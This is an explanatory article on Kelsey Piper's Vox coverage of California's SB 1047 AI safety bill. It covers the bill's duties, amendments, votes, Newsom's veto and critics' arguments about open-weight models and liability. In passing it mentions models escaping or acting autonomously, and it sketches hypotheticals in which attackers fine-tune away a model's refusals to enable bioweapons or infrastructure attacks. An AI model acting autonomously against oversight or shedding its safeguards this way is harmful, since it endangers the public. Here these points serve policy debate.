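# Kelsey Piper's Vox coverage of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

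## What SB 1047 required and what Piper published about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the most expensive AI models. The state's Attorney General could have sued companies that neglected those duties. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its sponsors (in California, outside groups that help draft and promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They responded to the veto in a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

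Kelsey Piper covered the bill for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox inspired by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. She had founded an effective altruism group as a student at Stanford. In May 2024, she reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. *The Team* page of the magazine The Argument now lists her as a staff writer.

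### Covered models and critical harms

The bill's duties applied to developers of a "covered model". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that much computing cost more than $100 million. Developers were to reasonably estimate this cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model by exposing it to more data, could also create a covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new one.

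California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both computing thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a model that cost $40 million to train, however capable it was, unless the legislature changed the law.

What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

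- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed.

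Many of the duties also applied to derivative models: exact copies, modified copies, and copies combined with other software. The clause on lightly fine-tuned copies is awkwardly worded. It covers fine-tuning with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so a literal reading could exclude the cheap fine-tuning that anyone can do. Participants in the 2024 debate generally took the clause to cover all fine-tuning below the computing threshold, and the dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, depended on that reading.

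### What a developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to have a written safety and security protocol, the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and cybersecurity strong enough to protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers.

In the protocol, the bill's central requirement, the developer had to describe how it would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests allowed for changes that others might make later, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance, and the developer would review the protocol every year and publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The Attorney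 General could ask for the unredacted version. No agency had to approve the protocol, and developers needed no licence to train or release a model.

Full shutdown, which critics called a "kill switch", meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The definition did not cover copies on other people's machines. A developer carrying out a full shutdown also had to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure.

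Before making the model available to the public or using it commercially, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that actions taken by the model could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Within 30 days of first release, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

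From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and make the auditor's report public, again with limited redactions.

The bill required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. The definition covered theft or escape of the model's parameters, a critical failure of the controls on the model, unauthorised use to cause critical harm, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so an ordinary malfunction would not have qualified.

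The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. Employees could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable grounds to think that their company was breaking the safety rules, or that *any* AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even to models below the cost threshold, and even if the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern.

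Legislators expanded these protections after the Assembly's privacy committee recommended doing so in June. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that the recommendation came shortly after several events at AI companies, including Vox's revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements, which Piper reported. It does not show that her articles caused the change.

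### Cloud providers, the state's own role, and penalties

The bill imposed some duties on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster by its network speed and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to collect the customer's identity, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

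The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The Government Operations Agency would have written new computing thresholds, auditing rules, and guidance on preventing critical harm, all of which would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

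The bill also included a separate project, CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. At this stage the project consisted only of a 14-member consortium and a report due by 1 January 2026, and both depended on funding from the legislature.

The bill left enforcement almost entirely to the Attorney General. Employees could ask a court for an injunction if a company violated their rights under the whistleblower section, but the general public gained no new right to sue. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. Operators of computing clusters, and auditors,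 faced much smaller fines of no more than $50,000 for a first violation. The Attorney General could also seek court orders and damages, including punitive damages, and the bill set no cap on the damages.

### How the text changed

These provisions changed repeatedly. The *Bill Texts* page on LegiScan, a legislation-tracking service, lists several amended versions from the spring and others dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The two most important rounds of changes came in the middle of the year, when Wiener responded to complaints from open-source developers, and on 15 August, when he accepted a larger set of changes after pressure from industry.

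| Subject | Earlier versions | Final version | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Duty not clearly limited to copies the developer still held | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Mid-2024 |
| Heavily modified models | No clear point at which the original developer's responsibility ended | Whoever fine-tunes past the threshold becomes the developer | Mid-2024 |
| State oversight | A new agency, the Frontier Model Division | The Board of Frontier Models and the existing Government Operations Agency | August |
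| False compliance statements | Penalty of perjury | No perjury provision | August |
| Suits by the Attorney General | Possible before any harm | Civil penalties for unsafe development mostly require harm or an imminent threat | August |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | August |

The March version of the bill already included a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Removing that entity left the bill with rule-making powers but no dedicated regulator.

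The August change only partly removed the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. The main civil penalty required harm or imminent danger, but the clause on court orders did not. As that clause was worded, the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to make a developer comply with the bill before anything had gone wrong.

The last row of the table concerns the standard a developer had to meet. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a company is liable only if it has acted carelessly. Courts would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

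Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contributed to the August amendments. *SB 1047 is amended*, an article in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of the bill, notes that the company shared some of the critics' concerns and added its own. Supporters regretted the concessions. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus listed the change to a reasonable care standard as one of the ways the bill had become weaker, but he still supported the bill.

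### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. The count was first reported as 41–9, but the final record is 48–16, probably because the Assembly lets members add their votes after the roll call. Because the text had changed since May, the Senate voted again on 29 August and approved it 30–9. Supporters often quoted the near-unanimous May vote, but that was on a stricter bill, and more senators opposed the milder version in August.

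The bill went to Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, as Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost.

### The articles

In her main explainer, *The AI bill that has Big Tech panicked*, Piper (2024) asks whether an AI assistant is more like a car or a search engine. She writes that she would probably be liable if she built a car far more dangerous than others, did no safety testing and people died, but probably not if she built a search engine that gave a killer instructions. She then argues that the bill demanded much less than its opponents claimed. The article mentions the Senate's 32–1 vote and was in circulation by 18 June 2024, so it appeared between late May and the middle of June.

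Vox later ran the same opening under the headline *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature*, which it must have written after the votes at the end of August. The timing matters to anyone using the article as a guide to the law, because Piper first wrote it about the June bill, which still included the Frontier Model Division and the perjury provision.

In July, Piper interviewed Wiener for her newsletter and raised the main objections to the bill: that nobody could say what an "unreasonable" risk was, that Meta might stop releasing its Llama models openly, and that California had more pressing problems. Wiener told her the shutdown requirement had been "very high on the list" of issues people raised with him, and that the mid-year amendments made clear that developers who had released a model openly did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies.

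Vox published a third article on 31 August, two days after the final Senate vote, and updated it on 29 September under the headline *California's governor has vetoed a historic AI safety bill*. Piper probably wrote it with her colleagues Sigal Samuel and Dylan Matthews. This is an inference from *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which recommends one Vox article by Piper alone and another by all three. Aaronson wrote the post while the bill was on Newsom's desk, which fits the timing of the August article.

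Besides these three pieces, Vox published a report on Anthropic's efforts to water down the bill before the August amendments. An article in The Nation (2024) quoted that report in mid-August.

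## Piper's case that the bill was modest

Piper and her colleagues made four claims in defense of SB 1047: makers of dangerous products are already held responsible for the harm they cause, the bill required testing that leading companies said they already did, its cost threshold exempted startups, and much of the opposition relied on false statements about the text. These claims support the conclusion that opponents exaggerated how much the bill would change, but they do not prove that it was a good idea.

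### Liability for harm

Piper's comparison of the car and the search engine works because American law treats the two differently. A carmaker that skips safety tests can expect lawsuits when people die. A search engine has much more protection, largely under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. In *Kill AI Bill*, the technology journalist Casey Newton also discussed Section 230, and thought the whole debate depended on whether to blame the AI or the person who used it.

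People use AI assistants much like search engines, but an assistant composes its own answers, and its developer decides how to train it and whether to test it. If that makes it more like a car than a search engine, then holding a careless developer responsible for a catastrophe requires no new legal principle.

Piper (2024) returned to this point in her July interview with Wiener, telling him that some objections seemed to involve "misunderstandings of tort law", the law of private lawsuits over injury and damage. Her example was the complaint that the bill was like making engine makers liable for car accidents. Wiener replied that they already are, because a crash victim can sue the maker if the engine's design contributed to the crash, though the victim has to prove negligence. He added that anyone can sue under tort law, while only the Attorney General could sue under his bill.

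Earlier in the interview, Wiener had said that most products were subject to strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful, and that he had rejected that rule for AI. This is somewhat inconsistent with his engine example, since under strict liability the victim would not have to prove negligence. But the inconsistency helps his case, because it means ordinary manufacturers often face a tougher rule than the one he proposed. A later article in Tech Policy Press likewise called the bill "notably more modest than liability regimes in other industries".

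Yet the same article maintained that other industries had this kind of accountability and AI did not. People who wanted AI companies to be liable therefore disagreed about whether existing law already made them so. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, whom Marcus quotes, argued that the bill was needed even if developers were already liable, because tort law cannot deter people who do not know that it applies to them. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, opposed the bill. But on a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea, partly because it would have helped clarify what reasonable care meant.

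Piper later extended the deterrence argument in an article for The Argument, where she wrote that AI companies will probably put real effort into preventing crimes and scams that their models assist if the law holds the companies responsible. This goes well beyond SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. She also leaves open whether the law does hold them responsible, which is treated as settled in the reply about engines.

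One sentence in Piper's explainer made the bill look narrower than it was. In the version Vox ran after the legislature passed the bill, she wrote that developers who did not meet its safety requirements would be liable if their system led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Those thresholds were part of the bill's definition of critical harm, not a minimum for a lawsuit. A violation that caused a single death could also have led to a civil penalty.

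### Tests the companies had already promised

Wiener told Piper that companies would have to do "the safety testing they all say they are currently doing", or intended to do. Their public promises support his claim. Brice (2024) noted in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, a report for Fortune, that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all made voluntary safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including those three, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model, in the extreme case, if they could not keep its severe risks below a set level. The release ban in SB 1047 was close to a legal version of that promise.

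The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), a prominent supporter of the bill, wrote that its requirements aligned closely with commitments that companies had made in Seoul and to the White House. He wanted to make those commitments law because he thought companies should not evaluate themselves and because a legal duty would hold competitors to the same rules.

This is a strong argument about the tests, since requiring them adds little work for companies that already do them, and the law is needed for those that don't. But a legal duty is a heavier burden than a promise, even when the tests are identical. A company can reinterpret or quietly drop its own commitment. Under SB 1047, it would also have had to pay for an outside audit every year and have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance, and it could have faced a lawsuit if the Attorney General thought its safeguards too weak.

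Anthropic already tested its models, but it objected to letting the state step in before any harm had occurred. According to The Nation, it proposed what it called a "deterrence model", in which developers would choose their own safety practices. If a model then caused a catastrophe, the developer would share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice and had materially contributed. Wiener liked most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. A researcher at another top company told The Nation that safety colleagues there seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and annoyed by Anthropic's letter.

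### Who would have had to comply

Very few companies could spend $100 million on a single training run in 2024. The think tank Brookings said the bill targeted only the largest developers and exempted small startups, small businesses and academics. A startup that built a product on another company's model would have had none of the developer's duties unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

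The bill could still have affected startups. Many build on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and they would have been worse off if the law had made Meta more cautious about releasing such models. Piper herself raised this concern with Wiener.

The bill was also less modest in its geographical reach. Wiener told Piper that it applied to everyone who did business in California, so a developer in Miami would have to comply too. This was his answer to the prediction that the bill would drive companies out of the state, since they would gain nothing by moving. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that the bill would have set a de facto national standard in the absence of federal law.

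### False statements about the text

In the joint article that Vox published at the end of August, Piper, Sigal Samuel and Dylan Matthews blamed part of the uproar on false claims about the bill's contents, including claims about perjury and federal guidance. Brookings also listed four significant misrepresentations by opponents, including ones about how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, what the perjury provision meant, and how far the "kill switch" requirement extended.

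Brookings also accepted that some criticism had been right. For example, the 16 May version of the bill let someone keep altering another company's model indefinitely without taking over liability for it. A complaint about that version that was out of date by July could have been accurate in May rather than made up.

Some of the most alarming statements about the bill were forecasts of its effects, so quoting its text cannot refute them. The Nation reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. A careful reading can only make such a forecast less plausible, by showing that the bill covered few companies and that they had already promised to do much of what it required.

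### The interview with Wiener

In the July interview, Piper raised opponents' objections with the bill's author. She began with the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, asking what counted as unreasonable and who would decide. She said many people in Silicon Valley distrusted regulators and expected them to abuse this kind of discretion.

Wiener did not really answer. He called SB 1047 "a light-touch bill in a lot of ways" and said he had left out licences, strict liability, and any need for an agency's permission before release. He said that if testing revealed a significant risk of catastrophe, developers would have to try to reduce it but would not have to eliminate it. This omits the ban Piper had asked about, which would have applied if the remaining risk was still unreasonable, even after a developer had reduced it. In practice, the Attorney General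 would have made the first judgement by deciding whether to sue, and a court would have made the final one. Piper did not press him. She next made her remark about misunderstandings of tort law, which gave him a much easier objection to answer.

She put the open-weight objection more fully, saying that developers had benefited from Llama and were "understandably scared" that fear of liability would make Meta less willing to release such models. Nobody wanted a genuinely dangerous model released, she added, but the worry was that companies would become far too conservative. Wiener pointed to the mid-year amendments on shutdown and on heavily modified models, which he said he had made in direct response to the open-source community. The amendments narrowed Meta's legal duties but did not settle Piper's question of how Meta's lawyers would react to the duties that remained, in particular its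 responsibility for lightly modified copies.

Piper also asked why Wiener was working on SB 1047 rather than on California's more pressing problems. He answered that he was doing both, and mentioned housing, mental health, addiction treatment, and bills on car break-ins and the sale of stolen goods. He said lawmakers had previously failed to get ahead of obvious problems with technology, such as data privacy. Opponents of California's privacy law had also predicted that it would destroy innovation.

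He accused some opponents of contradicting themselves by dismissing catastrophic risk as science fiction while insisting that they could not possibly be liable if a catastrophe happened. This argument works against people who feared only being sued after a disaster, but it does not answer those who objected to the cost of testing, audits and legal advice, which companies would pay for whether or not a disaster happened.

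Later in the interview, Piper spoke more in her own voice. She described the bill as "wildly popular everywhere except in Silicon Valley", citing the Senate's 32–1 vote and a poll in which 77 percent of Californians were in favour. She said the people who hated it were all in San Francisco, and asked Wiener how he, a senator from that city, had come to write it. He traced the bill to salons and dinners with AI technologists and startup founders in early 2023. He said he was both the best author for it, because he had access to brilliant people in the field, and the worst, because some of his constituents were unhappy.

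Piper then told Wiener that she struggled "as a reporter" to convey to people outside San Francisco that AI was "really, really big, really high stakes". Wiener agreed, and talked about possible cures for cancer before turning to the risks. She and the senator were on the same side in this exchange, and her comments on tort law and the bill's popularity were arguments for the bill. The interview is still useful as reporting because it records his answers to real objections and shows which ones he avoided.

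### The August article on the amendments and the lobbying

Piper, Samuel and Matthews published their joint article after Wiener had accepted the August amendments. They concluded that the final law would do "fairly little", and asked why people had fought over it so fiercely. They thought this was partly because opponents had organised against earlier versions, which were stronger than the one that passed. They also thought SB 1047 had come to stand for the question of whether government should take the dangers of AI seriously.

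People on both sides of the debate saw the bill as symbolic. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on Lawfare's podcast that it "became a litmus test". Marcus, who wanted Newsom to sign it, warned that if it failed, people would conclude that Big Tech always wins and nobody would bother to try again. He also expected its failure to damage later state and federal efforts.

The claim that the bill did "fairly little" is harder to assess. Aaronson, another supporter, thought it did "remarkably little" given the ferocity of the debate. Ball disagreed. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he pointed out that the identity checks on customers of large data centres were a major issue in themselves, yet people had barely discussed them, which he took as a sign of how ambitious the bill was. Ball has the stronger case if the measure is the number of new obligations, since the final text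 still combined audits, a release ban, whistleblower protections and duties for cloud providers. If the measure is how much a careful developer would have had to change its behaviour, Piper and her colleagues do.

The joint article also reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had publicly condemned the bill, had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom's, to work against it. Eight of California's Democrats in the House of Representatives and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also wanted a veto, according to the article.

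Roll Call (2024), which covers Congress, confirms that the eight House members opposed the bill and names Google among the other opponents. It also describes the critics as "eclectic" and includes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open-source software, so not all of the opposition came from companies protecting expensive models of their own.

Not everyone who wanted a veto thought the bill was too strong. Representative Zoe Lofgren told Newsom in August that it had "very little public safety benefit", which is uncomfortably close to "fairly little". If the bill would have changed little, it was harder to call it a heavy burden but also harder to justify passing it. Its supporters could reply that a few basic duties were worth having if catastrophe was a real possibility, so the dispute still depended on how serious the risk was.

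Aaronson noted that both sides were lobbying Newsom hard. On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging him to approve the bill, although several of their employers opposed it.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models according to their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He warned against curtailing innovation and wanted any rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems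 could do.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that anyone relying on the social network X would think Newsom had given up on regulating AI, when by his own count the governor had signed 17 other AI bills from the same session.

When Vox updated the joint article on the day of the veto, Piper, Samuel and Matthews wrote that Newsom thought the bill "did not go far enough". That fairly describes his remarks about smaller models, which SB 1047 would have left alone, but not his other objections. He also complained that the bill was too strict about the basic functions of large models and worried about innovation, and both are reasons for less regulation in those cases. Newsom wanted rules that covered more models but depended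 on how people used them, and such a law could have been stricter or more lenient overall.

Newsom's argument also went against one of the main reasons for calling the bill modest. Wiener had set a high cost threshold to exempt startups, and Newsom objected mainly to that threshold. A law that covered small but dangerous models would have had to cover some small companies, the outcome many of the bill's opponents said they feared.

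The update added the latest news but left the August analysis largely in place. That analysis attributed the fight to the bill's stronger early drafts, misinformation and symbolism. None of these explains Newsom's preference for rules based on how AI is used, which is a disagreement about how to regulate it. Readers could also easily conclude from the account of the lobbying that it caused the result. The lobbying may well have influenced Newsom, but doing what lobbyists wanted does not show that he did it because of them.

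Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 in 2025 also counts against the idea that he was holding out for a stronger bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener, as narrower than SB 1047. The new law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and Wiener told Pho that this was a mistake.

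## The critics' case against the bill and against the coverage

Piper compared SB 1047 with the law on cars and other products, but many of the bill's critics compared it with the law on software, and by that standard it was a large change. Software developers usually disclaim liability for what other people do with their code. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that these waivers had been a key part of open-source software's success, and that attacking them even lightly was "a radical step". He asked readers to imagine a similar law in 1984, the year the Macintosh launched, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines.

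SB 1047 was narrower than that imaginary law, because a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable. But under both, a company might have to answer for what a stranger did with its product, which was what worried Ball most.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut people off, but it can't do either once it has published the model's parameters. Suppose Meta spends $200 million training a new Llama model, teaches it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and publishes it. Someone then downloads the model, cheaply fine-tunes it to stop refusing, and uses it in an attack on a power grid that causes $600 million in damage. On the usual reading of the bill, the fine-tuned version is a derivative of Meta's model. Meta would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm before releasing the model, and the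 Attorney General could have sued if it had not.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought the only way to comply with the bill might be to keep a model's parameters private. His July 2024 article in Understanding AI, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, notes that the bill would not have covered any Llama model then available. Meta had trained the largest with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold, but the next generation could easily have exceeded it.

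Lee pointed out that people can turn trucks into bombs, yet nobody expects truck makers to certify that this will never happen. He also thought that models useful to attackers might be even more useful to people defending computer systems, and it was unclear whether a court would let Meta count that benefit in its favour. He wrote that a good lawyer, faced with an unclear law and millions of dollars in possible penalties, would tell the company to be cautious. Meta might therefore have held back a model even if it would have won in court.

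Lee wrote before the bill's standard changed to reasonable care in August. The change weakened his argument somewhat, but it did not settle what reasonable care meant for a company that could not control the copies.

Nick Moran, a commenter on Aaronson's blog post, thought the requirement was impossible to meet even in theory. He noted that the limits on fine-tuning did not apply to other kinds of modification. Someone could spend any amount of money combining the model with other software, or training a small set of extra parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. The developer would have to plan for software that might not exist yet. Moran concluded that the bill "effectively outlaws releasing the weights of a covered model", unless courts chose to ignore the rules on derivatives.

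Aaronson replied that removing those rules would "eviscerate the entire thing", because anyone with a model's parameters can easily strip out its safeguards. He imagined a company whose tests show that its model could help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes it. Someone else removes the refusals with a day of computing time and publishes the result, and a third party uses it to kill ten million people. Only the third party meant to kill anyone, but Aaronson thought the other two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that if fear of liability stopped the company from publishing the model, that was "the intended effect". Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, gave Lee much the same answer.

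Moran agreed that a model is dangerous if a day of fine-tuning can make it dangerous, but he offered a harder case. A developer removes all virology and bioengineering from its training data, so its model has no dangerous knowledge to unlock. An attacker trains a second, smaller model on unpublished virology research, spends $9 million fine-tuning the developer's model, links the two, and pays hundreds of millions of dollars to run the system until it designs a usable pathogen. The dangerous knowledge comes from the attacker, and Moran thought the developer could prevent this only by never publishing its model. He asked whether the bill would hold the developer responsible. If it would, he wanted supporters to admit that they aimed to ban the open release of covered models.

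Aaronson did not answer that question. Later in the thread, he wrote that the crux was whether someone could build an AI that was easy to modify to help "just about anyone" start pandemics or hack critical infrastructure. If so, he thought society would have to restrict access to it regardless of its intended use, as it does with nuclear bombs. That is a good reply to people who wanted to regulate only the uses of AI, but it does not address Moran's attacker, who is extremely rich and has secret research.

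In Moran's case, the developer would have had a reasonable defence under the final text, because removing the virology data is evidence of care and the developer could have argued that its model did not "materially enable" the harm. The company in Aaronson's example would have had a much weaker defence, because it knew about the danger and how easily others could remove the safeguards. Most real developers would have fallen between the two, having found no clear danger but being unable to rule out what others might add. The bill could well have made companies more reluctant to release the largest open-weight models, though it would not have banned open-weight models outright.

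### One law with many parts

Ball's other main complaint was the bill's scope. After the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that it was "a sweeping bill", though its supporters repeatedly called it light-touch. It combined liability for developers, a new oversight body, an auditing industry, customer checks by data centres, whistleblower protections and a public computing project. Of these, he thought only liability had received significant public debate. He suggested splitting the bill so legislators could consider audits, whistleblower protections and transparency separately.

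This is a fair criticism of how people debated the bill, and of Piper's coverage too, since her explainer and her interview with Wiener were mostly about liability and safety testing. It is weaker as a measure of the burden on companies. The public computing project, for example, would have required nothing of developers.

The more important objection was to the oversight body. Ball argued that the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name" after the August amendments, because the Board of Frontier Models had taken over most of its important functions. He expected the state's guidance to become binding in practice, whatever its legal status. He also asked why California should do this work, since the board needed experts on nuclear and biological weapons. If a developer had tested its model with the federal government, its safety plan might contain classified information, and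 giving the state an unredacted copy could break federal law.

Ball conceded that something like SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" of responding if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without mandatory testing was wildly irresponsible. He did not think AI had reached that point, and he wanted policy to react to known facts instead of predictions. A commenter on Aaronson's blog compared the bill to regulating the first car manufacturers before anyone had died in an accident. Aaronson asked in reply whether nuclear power should have gone unregulated until its first disaster.

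### Unclear standards and copied safety plans

Courts usually apply the reasonable care standard in fields with established safety practices. Ball complained that the bill "mandates AI safety standards that simply do not exist". Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who opposed the bill, said at a Y Combinator event in July that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply.

Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, an article on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, illustrated the problem with a formula from negligence law. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, a company must take a precaution if

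B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss the accident would cause. Rinehart quoted a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten who set L at $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, and P at 10 percent. The formula would then require any precaution that cost less than $10 trillion.

The commenter admitted that no court would hear such a case, because nobody would be left to sue. The calculation also assumes that a single precaution removes the whole risk. If the precaution lowered the probability by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the formula would justify spending up to $1 billion. That figure is far less absurd, but a company's legal duty would still depend on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

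A commenter called Neil raised the concern on Aaronson's blog that companies unsure what counts as careful might copy each other. He was replying to Aaronson's argument that people who thought AI could not cause serious harm had no reason to fear liability for it. Neil said that companies would have to write safety plans in advance, that courts would later use those plans to judge whether they had acted reasonably, and that a company's best defence would be that it had done the same as everyone else. The bill's text supports this, since it required courts to compare a developer's plan with those of similar companies.

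Neil thought this would work well if the shared plan happened to be right, and would waste money if AI turned out not to be very dangerous. He worried most that the shared plan would miss something. Every company would then fail in the same way, and all of them would probably escape liability because they had followed normal practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, disagreed. He argued that a variety of approaches helps only if something selects the better ones, and that without the bill, competition between companies selected for worse ones. Under SB 1047, companies would at least have needed a plan that looked good to outsiders. He admitted that such a plan would not necessarily be good, but thought requiring one was better than letting companies have no plan or keep theirs secret.

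Variety could also make a catastrophe more likely. If ten companies use different plans, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing disastrously, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent. If all ten use the same plan and succeed or fail together, the chance is 5 percent, but a failure would affect all ten. Whether copying is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether one failure would already be a catastrophe.

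Ball wanted comparisons between companies to count for more, as he thought they would have under Anthropic's proposal. He feared the final wording would lead to something close to strict liability. His preferred rule would have given companies more certainty, but also a stronger reason to copy each other.

### The investors' case

Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, opposed the bill in June in a letter from its founders. About half of its companies worked on AI, according to *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), and its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech'". The bill was aimed at the largest models, but the founders worried about its indirect effects. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that they feared it could hold back open-source AI, which many startups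 rely on, and "undermine competition".

Venture capitalists made similar predictions. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, the venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned of "severe unintended consequences" and said more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised money since 2020. That figure doesn't measure how many of those companies the bill would have affected.

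Andreessen Horowitz gave a more detailed account in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its own partners. Midha argued that nobody knew whether the $100 million threshold included salaries, data or earlier training runs, and that large companies with "armies of lawyers" would shape the definition to suit themselves. The bill's final text largely resolved this by counting only computing power.

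Midha also predicted that the bill would soon cover many more models as AI training became more efficient. That was a reasonable fear about the version the Senate passed in May, which also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Wiener then removed that wording and added the cost threshold, which had the opposite effect. Lee pointed out that as computing became cheaper, companies could train ever more powerful models for less than $100 million, and the law might end up "toothless".

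Midha would have opposed the bill even with clearer definitions, because he wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and punishment only for people who misuse models. He compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. In Piper's version, the carmaker had sold an unusually dangerous car without testing it. The better comparison depends on how dangerous the AI model was when its developer released it, and the bill required testing partly to find that out.

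Wiener answered both organisations in an open letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), though he also called them respected and talented. Andreessen Horowitz replied in August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Pirate Wires (2024) reported that in the letter the firm called the bill "troublingly vague", said it favoured closed models over open ones, and accused Wiener of making legal claims that did not match the bill's text.

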